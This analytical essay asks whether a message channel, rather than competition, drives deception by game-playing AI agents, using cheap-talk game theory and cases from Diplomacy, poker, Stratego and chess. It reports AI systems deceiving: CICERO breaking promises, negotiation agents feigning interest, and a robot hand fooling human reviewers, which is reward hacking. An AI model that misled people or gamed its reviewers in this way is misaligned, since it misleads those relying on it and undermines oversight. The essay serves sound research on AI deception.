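# Does a message channel, rather than competition, make game-playing AI agents deceive?

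## The claim, and the features of games it depends on

Game-playing AI agents are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, poker or Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War. Many of the strongest learn by self-play, that is, by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Researchers describe some of these agents as deceptive and rarely say so of others. The difference seems to be whether the agent can send messages.

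The rules of chess give a program no way to state a preference or make a promise, and its opponent sees the whole board and every past move. A program that bargains over books and hats can say that it wants the books, which are worth nothing to it, and later give them up as if this were a sacrifice. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, reports that negotiation agents Facebook researchers trained in 2017 feigned interest in much this way. The survey also covers CICERO, a Diplomacy agent from the same company (by then Meta), which broke promises to human players.

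The chess program and the negotiator both try to get the best result they can, so competition alone does not obviously explain the difference between them. One explanation is that the negotiator has a message channel, which lets players send each other signals that are not moves in the game. In most of the games discussed here, the messages are also cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and sending them does not directly change anyone's payoff.

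### Three forms of the claim

"The channel is the source of deception" can mean several things, and evidence against one version may leave another standing.

The necessity claim is that agents deceive only if they have a message channel. One well-documented agent that misleads its opponents through moves alone would refute it.

The sufficiency claim is that a message channel is enough to produce deception. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because two players who want exactly the same outcome gain nothing by misleading each other. A more reasonable version is that a channel produces deception wherever the players' interests conflict at all. Agents that tell the truth even when a false statement would benefit them would be evidence against that version.

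The form claim is more modest: it holds that conflict produces the deception and the channel only changes its form and visibility. On this view, agents bluff when they are silent and lie when they can talk, and observers notice the lies more readily. To test the claim, researchers have to run comparable agents in the same game with and without a channel. They also need a measure of deception that works in both conditions, which is harder to achieve.

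Park and colleagues do not quite endorse any of these. They find deception especially likely in games with "a social element", and they include poker, although poker programs exchange no words.

### Four features on which games differ

Whether a game has a message channel depends partly on how one separates messages from moves. Plaat's (2026) textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play*, describes betting in poker as a way to signal the quality of a hand or to mislead others about it. But a bet also puts chips at risk and changes what the players can win, so it is a move that carries information. Poker as programs play it has no separate message channel.

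Private information is something one player knows and another does not, such as a hidden card or how much an item is worth to them. Chess and Go have none because they are games of perfect information, in which every player sees the whole state of the game and all past moves. A chess player may have a plan, but the opponent can find a good reply by studying the board. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in two-player games of this kind, it is enough to pick the highest-value move every time, with no randomness. This is unsound when cards or pieces are hidden, because a fully predictable player reveals what it holds.

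Players' interests in a game can range from completely opposed to completely aligned. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this formally as a game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies π (Σᵢ uᵢ(π) = 0). In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. With three or more players, the payoffs may still sum to zero while two players gain together at the expense of a third, so any given pair can have something to negotiate about. This is probably why Plaat, who treats poker as a game for many players, lists it as non-zero-sum, although two-player poker is strictly zero-sum.

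Players may also make plans simultaneously or in secret. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) explains that when both sides move at once, each tries to conceal its choice until the last moment and to avoid being predictable. Plaat counts such games among those with imperfect information, because each player holds a secret at the time of moving. For questions about deception, it helps to distinguish hidden plans from hidden cards, because a player can change a plan but not a card. A player who describes a plan truthfully may later make that description false by changing the plan.

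| Game | Message channel | Private information | Degree of conflict | Simultaneous or hidden plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | None | Zero-sum | No, players alternate |
| Go | None | None | Zero-sum | No, players alternate |
| Poker, two players | None apart from the bets | Each player's cards | Zero-sum | No, players alternate |
| Stratego | None | Identity of each piece | Zero-sum | Secret setup, then players alternate |
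| Item-splitting negotiation | Yes | Value of each item to each side | Mixed-motive | The split each side would accept |
| Diplomacy without talk (no-press) | None | None on the board | Mixed-motive | Yes, secret simultaneous orders |
| Diplomacy with talk (press) | Yes | None on the board, though talks may be private | Mixed-motive | Yes, secret simultaneous orders |

Ordinary Diplomacy has a message channel and chess does not, but the games also differ in the degree of conflict, the secrecy of plans and the number of players (seven in Diplomacy, two in chess). If a Diplomacy agent deceives and a chess agent does not, any of these differences could be the reason, so comparing the two games cannot isolate the effect of the channel.

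The overlap arose partly from how the research developed. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) note in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that most work on game-playing AI has dealt with two-player zero-sum games because they are easier to analyse mathematically. Players in such games have no alliance to form and nothing to negotiate. When researchers moved on to games with talk, they moved to games with mixed motives at the same time.

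Some pairs of rows in the table make better comparisons. Chess and Stratego both have two strictly opposed players who alternate moves and don't talk, and they differ mainly in that Stratego hides the pieces. Press and no-press Diplomacy are even more alike. Kramár and colleagues describe them as exactly the same game, except that players can communicate in the press version.

### The rules of Diplomacy

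Much of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, a game in which seven players each take one of the Great Powers of Europe: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Turkey. On the map, 34 provinces are supply centers. A power may keep one army or fleet for each center it controls, and the first to control 18 wins. The surviving players can also agree to end the game early and share a draw. According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the random assignment of countries at the start is the only element of chance.

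All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. The attacker needs a support order, in which another unit gives up its own move to lend its strength. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975), who designed the game, gives the example of an army moving from Brest to Picardy with support from a fleet in the English Channel. The army attacks with a strength of two, so a single unsupported unit in Picardy has to retreat. Players can also support each other's units, which makes allies valuable. No player can do well alone for long, but a winner eventually has to turn on whoever helped.

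Before each turn the players negotiate, for half an hour at the start of the game and a quarter of an hour on later turns. They may go into another room, spread rumours, write treaties or threaten each other, but nothing they say or write is binding. Renegade Game Studios, in its quick-start rules for another edition, mentions lying during negotiations as part of the game, but advises players that being allowed to say anything doesn't necessarily mean they should. After negotiating, each player writes orders in secret, and everyone reveals them at the same time.

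The secret orders create uncertainty even when nobody speaks. Calhamer describes a position where Italy owns Tunis and Naples and has one fleet nearby, while a Turkish fleet threatens both. If the two fleets head for the same port, they block each other and Italy keeps both ports. If they head for different ports, Turkey takes one. Each player wants the other to guess wrong, and would want this just as much if they couldn't talk.

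### Two definitions of deception

Park and colleagues say that a system deceives when it systematically causes others to believe false things in pursuit of some end other than truth, such as winning or pleasing a user. This requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs, not just an isolated error. They deliberately do not require the system to have literal beliefs or goals, because philosophers disagree about whether present AI systems have them, and because the harm to the person misled does not depend on whether they do.

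This definition is broad. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that human reviewers thought it had grasped the ball and approved. The system had no awareness of the reviewers and used no language. A later survey with almost the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the outcome must benefit the deceiving system, and bases its definition on the theory of animal signals, which doesn't require language either.

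Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors took a different route in *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), and made intention central. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about φ, and
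- S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here through behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content with a different policy, provided that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

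Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats. A weak S gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends. When T sees S defend, its best move is to hold back, because nine in ten defenders are strong. When S is weak, T therefore wrongly acts as if S were strong. The intention test is also met, because a weak S would retreat and get all 3 points if T were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to influence T. All the conditions hold even though S sends no message.

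In this example, T knows how often defenders are weak but is mistaken about the particular opponent it faces. Some readers may feel that this is too little to count as deception, and the same doubt arises about bluffing in poker.

Neither definition mentions language, so neither settles the necessity claim in advance. A definition in terms of false statements would make the claim trivially true. The intention-based definition can classify a single act, but only if an investigator knows what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Investigators can apply Park's definition to a record of past behaviour, but it also covers systems that "deceive" only in a weak sense.

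### Lies, broken commitments, bluffs, feints and withheld facts

A lie is a statement that the speaker presents as true but believes to be false. The negotiator that claims to value the books is lying if its own list of values assigns them zero.

A speaker breaks a commitment by promising an action and then not taking it, whether or not they planned this. In an example from the Diplomacy rulebook, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army into Prussia and a fleet into the space that the German army would vacate. The Russian army stays, so neither German unit can move. The rulebook calls this a lie, which is right if Russia meant to stay when it made the promise. If Russia changed its mind while writing orders, it broke a commitment without lying, though Germany would see the same message and the same moves in both cases.

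A bluff makes a player's hidden position look stronger than it is. In one example from Park and colleagues, the poker program Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding. A feint suggests one plan while the player carries out another. In another of their examples, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, sent forces to an area as a distraction, with no attack to follow.

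Withholding a fact is deceptive under either definition only when it leads the other player to believe something untrue. DeepNash, the Stratego program of Perolat and colleagues, once passed up a chance to capture an enemy piece of rank 6 with its own 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. The opponent remained ignorant of that piece's rank, which is not the same as holding a false belief about it.

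### Why words are easier to check than moves

An investigator can check an agent's statements against a record. If an agent says it values books, the payoff table shows whether it does. Promises can be even easier to check. Kramár and colleagues represent an agreement between two Diplomacy agents as a pair of sets, (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), which contain the actions each side may still take. An agent breaks the agreement if it chooses an action outside its set. Under a "peace" contract, for instance, it may not move into a province the other side occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centers, or help anyone else to do so. A computer can count the breaches over thousands of games without anyone having to judge motive.

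A move has no such content. Opponents infer a strong hand from a large bet because of how people usually bet, though the player has not claimed to have one. When DeepNash chases an opponent's piece with a low-ranking Scout, an observer may say that it is pretending the Scout is a 10. Perolat and colleagues say that they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might naturally interpret it. Similarly, one has to know AlphaStar's plan to tell whether its distraction, in which troops march out and turn back, was a feint or an abandoned attack.

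Sahbane and colleagues turned the intention-based definition into a working test of moves. The test examines every possible setting of the game, which is easy when there are only a handful but, as they acknowledge, might become intractable in larger games. Stratego, for example, has about 10⁶⁶ possible deployments for each player at the start.

So a count of false statements and broken promises will be zero for a silent poker program, however often it bluffs. If the same agents appear more deceptive once they can talk, part of the increase may come from the measurement, and this is the main reason to take the form claim seriously. But the count can also miss deception by agents that talk. A bargainer can mislead with a true but selective statement, and checking each sentence against the facts would not reveal it.

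## What game theory predicts when players can talk

Sending a cheap-talk message costs nothing, but the listener may act on it, and the speaker often cares a great deal about what the listener does. Farrell and Rabin (1996) therefore argue in *Cheap Talk* that whether the speaker gains by misleading the listener depends mostly on how far their interests conflict. They reject two views that economists have tended to hold, one that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when talk is free, and the other that people who can talk will settle on a good outcome.

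### Two players with opposed interests

The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* include a small game based on the D-Day landings of 1944. The Allies attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans have to guess which one to defend. The table gives the Allies' payoff, and the German payoff is its negative. The Allies gain more from attacking an undefended Calais than an undefended Normandy because Calais is closer to England.

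| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

The Allies do best by being unpredictable. If they attack Calais with probability 0.4, they average 0.2 whichever target the Germans defend. The Germans can hold them to that average, whichever target they attack, by defending Calais with probability 0.6. This average is the value of the game, meaning that the Allies can guarantee themselves that much and the Germans can stop them from getting more.

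Suppose the Allies may now announce a target beforehand. Whatever they announce, they can still randomise as before, which guarantees them at least 0.2. The Germans can ignore the announcement and keep defending Calais with probability 0.6, which still limits the Allies to 0.2, so the value of the game is unchanged.

The same reasoning covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, including games with hidden cards, because all such games have a value and a player can always ignore messages. It fails with three or more players, since two of them may use messages to team up against a third.

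A chat window would be of little use to a chess program playing a copy of itself. If self-play brings both copies close to optimal play, they should learn to ignore the messages. But the guarantee holds only for a player who plays the optimal strategy. If the Germans always defended the target that the Allies named, the Allies could name Normandy, attack Calais and collect 2 every time, ten times the value of the game.

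A poker player can ignore an opponent's remark but not a bet. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) considers zero-sum games in which an informed player acts partly at random and the opponent sees the action. Equilibria of this kind typically involve deception, and the standard example is bluffing in poker. Theory therefore predicts that rational players in two-player zero-sum games mislead each other with their moves and achieve nothing with their words, which is roughly the opposite of the channel explanation.

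### Hidden facts and partly shared interests

When players' interests overlap, a listener may have good reason to pay attention to what a speaker says. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that suits high ability or an undemanding one that suits low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. If Sally would also be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her.

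In a second version, the demanding job is better paid, and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would therefore claim high ability even if she lacked it, so the claim carries no information and does not fool Rayco. Rayco gains 1 from putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch, so without information about her ability it gives her the undemanding job. A less able Sally gains nothing by lying, and an able Sally misses out on a job she would have done well.

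This outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. Such an equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, including the version where Sally has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd in that version, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

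*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker knows a number t, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message from the speaker and chooses a number y. The listener wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The speaker wants y to equal t + b and loses (y − t − b)². Both know b, the speaker's bias.

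The speaker cannot report t exactly in equilibrium here. If the listener believed the report, the speaker would add b. If the listener subtracted something to correct for this, the speaker would add that amount as well. Equilibrium reports are instead vague, and in effect reveal only which of several intervals contains t. The speaker can no longer exaggerate modestly, because the next message up would overshoot too far.

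The intervals follow from a condition on their boundaries, a₀ = 0 < a₁ < … < a_N = 1. A listener who knows only that t lies in a given interval chooses its midpoint. A speaker whose t falls exactly on a boundary aᵢ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or speakers close to the boundary would switch. The speaker's ideal action, aᵢ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

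aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, the N lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The lower interval has length 0.3. A speaker with t below 0.3 sends the low message, and the listener chooses 0.15. A speaker with t above 0.3 sends the high message, and the listener chooses 0.65. At t = 0.25, the speaker would like the listener to choose 0.35, but sends the low message because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Once b reaches 0.25, two intervals are impossible and only babbling is left.

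The next table shows how the most informative equilibrium changes with the bias. The last column gives the share of cases in which the listener would have chosen better if it had heard the next lower message.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Listener's average squared error | Cases where a lower message would have been better for the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 10% |
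| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 20% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

Rational listeners learn less as the conflict grows, but they aren't systematically fooled, because the number they choose for each message is right on average. Individual messages can still lead them to worse choices. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.35, the speaker sends the high message and the listener chooses 0.65, although 0.15 would have been closer to t. Sobel calls a message like this damaging. The listener knows that such messages will sometimes be sent, but can avoid being harmed by them only by ignoring the speaker altogether, which would be worse.

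Averaged over all values of t, both the speaker and the listener would be better off if the speaker were unable to lie. With b = 0.1, the speaker's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the listener always knew the truth.

A speaker with private information may also prefer to withhold it. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she says which, Rayco hires her to do it and she gets a payoff of 2. If she refuses, Rayco hires her as a manager who chooses the task herself, and she gets 3. In theory, there is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but it requires Rayco to interpret even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. If she could refuse to answer and be understood as refusing, she would presumably do so.

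### When a stated plan is believable

A player can still change an announced plan, so Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements of intention. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it.

Telling a friend "I'm off to Eatery 2" when you hope to meet them for dinner passes both tests, but a promise to work hard in a prisoner's dilemma fails both. In their version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does, and always wants the other to work hard. A rational listener therefore has no reason to believe the promise, and someone who does believe it might keep their side of the bargain and get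 5.

The harder case is the Stag Hunt, which Farrell and Rabin take from Aumann (1990). Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, decide separately whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. The table shows Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the statement is self-committing. But Artemis would want Calliope to believe her even if she had already decided to hunt rabbits, because she gets 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and only 7 if Calliope competes for the rabbits. The statement isn't self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that it should have no effect.

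Farrell and Rabin find this argument strong but suspect that talk would help the hunters coordinate considerably. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes the same disagreement, in which Farrell considers a self-committing statement enough to ensure coordination, while Aumann also requires it to be self-signaling.

Calliope might hesitate because, with these payoffs, hunting stag is worth the risk only if she thinks the probability that Artemis will do the same is above 7/8. If Calliope trusts her, Artemis has no reason to deceive her, since Artemis would get more from hunting stag together. She has a reason to deceive Calliope only if she expects to hunt rabbits anyway, perhaps because she doubts that Calliope will believe her. Distrust can therefore lead a player to make a false promise even when both players would rather cooperate.

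Repeated dealings create a similar problem. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that could raise their profits by both restricting output, each returning to full production if the other cheats. If both firms care enough about future profits, an invitation to restrict output is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a firm that intends to cheat also benefits if its rival holds back for one period. Farrell and Rabin do not conclude that such talk is harmless, and they note that antitrust law and most of the experimental evidence suggest it is not.

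### What changes when some listeners are credulous

The Allies feinted at Calais before landing in Normandy, which seems pointless if messages between enemies are worthless. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from this case and allows some players to be less than fully rational. Among these players, some speakers always tell the truth and others always lie, while some listeners believe what they hear and others assume the opposite. The remaining players are rational and take this mixture into account.

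A simplified version shows how lying can pay. An attacker announces one of two equally valuable targets, and the attack succeeds if the defender guards the other one. A share q of defenders believe the announcement, and the rest guess at random. The attacker can't tell which kind of defender it faces. If it attacks the target that it did not name, it always beats the believers and beats the guessers half the time:

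q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2

With q = 0.4, lying succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 30% for attacking the named target and 50% without a channel. The players' interests are just as opposed as in the D-Day game, so the gain over 50% comes entirely from the believers.

Now suppose that the other defenders stop guessing and learn to expect the lie. If they all guard the unnamed target, a lie fools only the believers and succeeds 40% of the time, while the truth succeeds 60% of the time. The attacker would switch to telling the truth, and the other defenders would then want to adjust again. Play settles when the attacker lies half the time and the other defenders guard the unnamed target five times out of six. The attacker's success rate is back to 50%. The believers are also right half the time now, because the other defenders have removed the advantage of lying.

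This protection fails when more than half of the defenders are believers. With q = 0.7, the attacker lies every time, fooling only the believers, and wins 70% of its attacks even if every sophisticated defender guards the unnamed target. Crawford finds similar equilibria in some leading cases of his fuller model, where rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

Whether a message channel is sufficient for successful deception therefore depends on who is listening, since the same channel and the same conflict of interest can produce a great deal of it or none. Agents that learn only by playing opponents who take messages at face value should learn to lie to them. If the opponents also learn, the advantage of lying may shrink or disappear.

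Even without a message channel, a player can mislead an opponent with a move, as it might with a false announcement, and then exploit the mistaken belief. Sobel describes a model by Ettinger and Jehiel in which two players play a zero-sum game twice. The first player is equally likely to be a simple type, who always plays "up", or a rational type. The second player knows that the rational type plays "up" half the time overall, but doesn't distinguish its opening moves from its later ones. Both types open with "up". After seeing this, the second player puts the chance of facing the simple type at 2/3, when it is really 1/2, and prepares for another "up". The rational player then plays "down" and gets the highest payoff in the game.

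### Lying and deceiving come apart

Sobel defines a lie in the ordinary way, based only on a message's accepted meaning and what the speaker knows. He calls a message deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, so identifying deception also requires knowing how the listener interprets the message.

A lie may deceive nobody. If every letter of recommendation overstates the candidate's abilities and every reader allows for this, the letters contain lies but the readers still form accurate beliefs. When all the players in Crawford's game are rational, the attacker's announcement may well be false, but the defender ignores it and so cannot be deceived.

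Deception can also occur without a lie. Sobel discusses a model of feints by Hendricks and McAfee, in which an attacker divides its resources between two fronts and the defender sees the division only imperfectly. The attacker wants to concentrate on the more valuable front but have the defender expect the attack on the other. Sobel finds that the equilibrium involves bluffing and deception but no lies, because the division of resources has no accepted meaning. Both players are rational and have no separate message channel, so by his definition of deception, the model is a counterexample to the claim that deception requires such a channel.

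Words and beliefs are even more loosely related in pure cheap talk. In the two-interval example above, the speaker could send the high message by saying "t is at least 0.3", which is true, or "t is exactly 1", which is almost always false. A listener who understands the code would take the same action either way. Sobel proves that any equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model can have an honest speaker, and that any informative one can also have a dishonest speaker, with the same outcomes. The number of false sentences would differ greatly between the two versions, but the listener would learn the same amount from each.

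Whether a fully rational listener can be deceived depends partly on how deception is defined. In an example that Sobel takes from Madarász, a speaker earns money by reporting that the state is high, but pays a larger penalty if the state is low and the listener checks. Checking is sometimes too expensive. The speaker reports honestly when the state is high and lies some of the time when it is low. The listener knows how often the speaker lies, but can't tell which unchecked reports are false. Sobel counts the false reports as deceptive. He also discusses Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who call a belief false only if it conflicts with the speaker's actual strategy. By their definition, rational listeners in equilibrium are never deceived. The same problem of definition arises for the weak player who defends in the war game of Sahbane and colleagues.

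*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker who wants the listener to overestimate them, but whom lying hurts through penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Larger lies hurt more. Almost every speaker still exaggerates, because the listener expects exaggeration and would underestimate anyone who told the plain truth.

Suppose the earlier model keeps its quadratic losses, but t can be any number and the speaker loses an additional k(m − t)² for claiming that t is m. In one equilibrium, the speaker always claims t + b/k and the listener always subtracts b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, every claim is too high by 0.2, but the listener still learns t exactly. A listener who believed the same claims would overestimate t by 0.2 every time.

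In Kartik's own model, t has a maximum, and speakers near it run out of room to exaggerate, so they send the same messages and the listener can't tell them apart. The speaker gets close to telling the truth as the penalty for lying becomes very large. As the penalty approaches zero, the claims become extremely inflated and reveal less. Kartik stresses that the listener isn't systematically deceived, because they adjust for the inflation.

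### What people do in experiments

People seem to be more honest than these models assume. Kartik cites experiments, including Gneezy's (2005) study of lying for gain, that suggest people are intrinsically averse to lying even when messages don't directly affect payoffs. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) found that promises can raise cooperation, although a purely selfish player would break them whenever doing so was profitable.

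Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which bargainers who could talk gained more from trade than is theoretically possible for self-interested players with private information. They also suggest that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often want to cooperate as long as the other person does. These players' preferences differ somewhat from the payoffs on paper, which makes a promise to cooperate more believable.

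*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) reviews experiments in which both speakers and listeners depart from the theory. In several of them, people revealed more than equilibrium predicts, even when they met only once. Some listeners put too much trust in speakers who had an obvious motive to mislead, while others were too cautious. The small language models in the paper's own experiments fit neither the theory nor this human pattern.

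Believing what others say makes some sense if most speakers dislike lying, but it leaves people exposed to a speaker who doesn't. An agent trained only to win has no aversion to lying unless its designers or its training data supply one, so in a game against people it may be like the attacker facing many believers.

### Conditions for deceptive talk

Deceptive talk can do harm only when the players' interests conflict to some degree. Sobel shows that when players have identical payoffs, no equilibrium message leaves the listener worse off than another message would have. The speaker must also have something to hide, but this can be just a secret plan, as in Diplomacy.

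The listener must also be willing to act on what the speaker says. Shared interests can give the listener good reason to do so, as they do when the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model is small. Otherwise the speaker has to rely on the listener's habit or inexperience. Among rational players, then, more conflict does not always mean more misleading talk. In the table above, the share of damaging messages reaches 20% at a bias of 0.2 and drops to zero at 0.25, where the listener ignores the messages.

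## Agents that play without messages: chess, poker, Stratego and silent Diplomacy

If deception needs a message channel, programs that cannot send messages should not deceive. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built several strong programs of this kind, for games from chess to silent Diplomacy. Chess programs seem to fit the prediction best.

### Self-play on an open board

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules and starting from random moves. Plaat considers it the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

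Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. The program then searches ahead, simulating many continuations and favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. The number of times the search visits each move gives a new and usually better set of probabilities, π. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

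l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and −πᵀ log p is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest.

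Nothing in this loop rewards AlphaZero for misleading an opponent. The search uses the same network and the same board position to choose the opponent's replies. If a move works only when the opponent overlooks a reply, its estimated value falls once the search finds that reply. The opponent can also see where every piece is, so AlphaZero can't exploit a false belief about the position.

### Traps and swindles

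Human chess players try to mislead each other. They set traps, such as leaving a pawn that looks safe to capture when capturing it loses the game. A losing player may try a swindle, a trick that a careful opponent would see through.

Suppose a player can either make a safe move that leads to a draw or set a trap that wins if the opponent goes wrong and loses otherwise. If the opponent goes wrong with probability e, the trap is worth

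e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1

Setting a trap is better than a draw only if e, the chance that the opponent falls for it, is above 1/2. In a lost position, where ordinary moves are worth −1, the trap is better whenever e is above zero. A losing player therefore has little reason not to try one.

AlphaZero evaluates moves by their expected result against an opponent as strong as itself, for which e is close to zero. It would avoid the trap in the drawn position, and in the lost one it would rate the trap barely higher than any other losing move. Early in training, when both sides play badly, crude traps probably succeed quite often. But the same network plays both sides, so it should also learn to answer them.

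A program that modelled a weaker opponent would have a reason to set traps, and these could count as deception under the intention-based definition. Suppose the program offers a pawn in order to make the opponent take it. The opponent acts as though the pawn were safe to take, and the program does not believe that it is. One objection is that the program conceals only its own analysis, so the opponent has all the facts and has miscalculated. Deliberate traps are perhaps a borderline case, but they suggest that the absence of deception in AlphaZero's play depends partly on its training against an equal.

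### Bluffing in a three-card game

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player then bets another chip or checks (passes). If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If the first player checks, the second can also check or can bet, in which case the first must call or fold. If neither player folds, the higher card wins the pot.

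Let the first player bet a jack with probability α and a king with probability β. When a second player with a queen faces a bet, folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If only kings ever bet, the queen should always fold, and a king never wins more than one chip. If jacks bet too often, the queen should always call. In equilibrium the queen is indifferent:

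(2α − 2β)/(α + β) = −1, so β = 3α

The first player bets a king three times as often as a jack. The probability of betting a king, β, can't be more than 1, so the probability of betting a jack, α, can take any value from 0 to 1/3, and each gives an equilibrium. Similar reasoning gives the rest of the strategy.

| Card | First player's opening | First player, after checking and facing a bet | Second player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check |
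|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α | Folds | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability α + 1/3 | Calls with probability 1/3 | Checks |
| King | Bets with probability 3α | Calls | Calls | Bets |

If α is 0, the first player never opens with a bet, but the second player still bluffs with a jack one time in three after a check. At least one player therefore bluffs in every equilibrium of the game.

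When the first player bluffs with a jack, the bluff works only if the second player has the queen and folds it, which happens with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The average result is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1, the same as if the first player had checked. The first player benefits from bluffing on other hands, when they bet with a king and the second player calls with a queen because the bet might have been a bluff.

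Whether the second player is deceived depends on the definition of deception. With α = 1/3, a second player who holds a queen and sees a bet should put the chance that the first player holds a jack at 1/4. If the first player had checked with the jack, the second would have known the card, because at this value of α the first player always bets with a king. The bluff leaves the second player's belief further from the truth than a check would have, so it is deceptive by Sobel's test. Under the stricter definition of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, the second player isn't deceived, because one in four of these bets comes from a jack.

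### Poker programs

Researchers cannot solve full-size poker by hand, but programs can find good approximate strategies for it. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. Their later program Pluribus, whose bluffing came up earlier, beat human experts at six-player tables. One would expect any program that gets close to equilibrium play to bluff, for the same reason as in Kuhn's game, even if its designers give it no preference for deception and no model of human psychology.

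We can't learn much about alliances from poker, even with six players. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that players often fold early until only two are left, and that the rules strictly forbid collusion.

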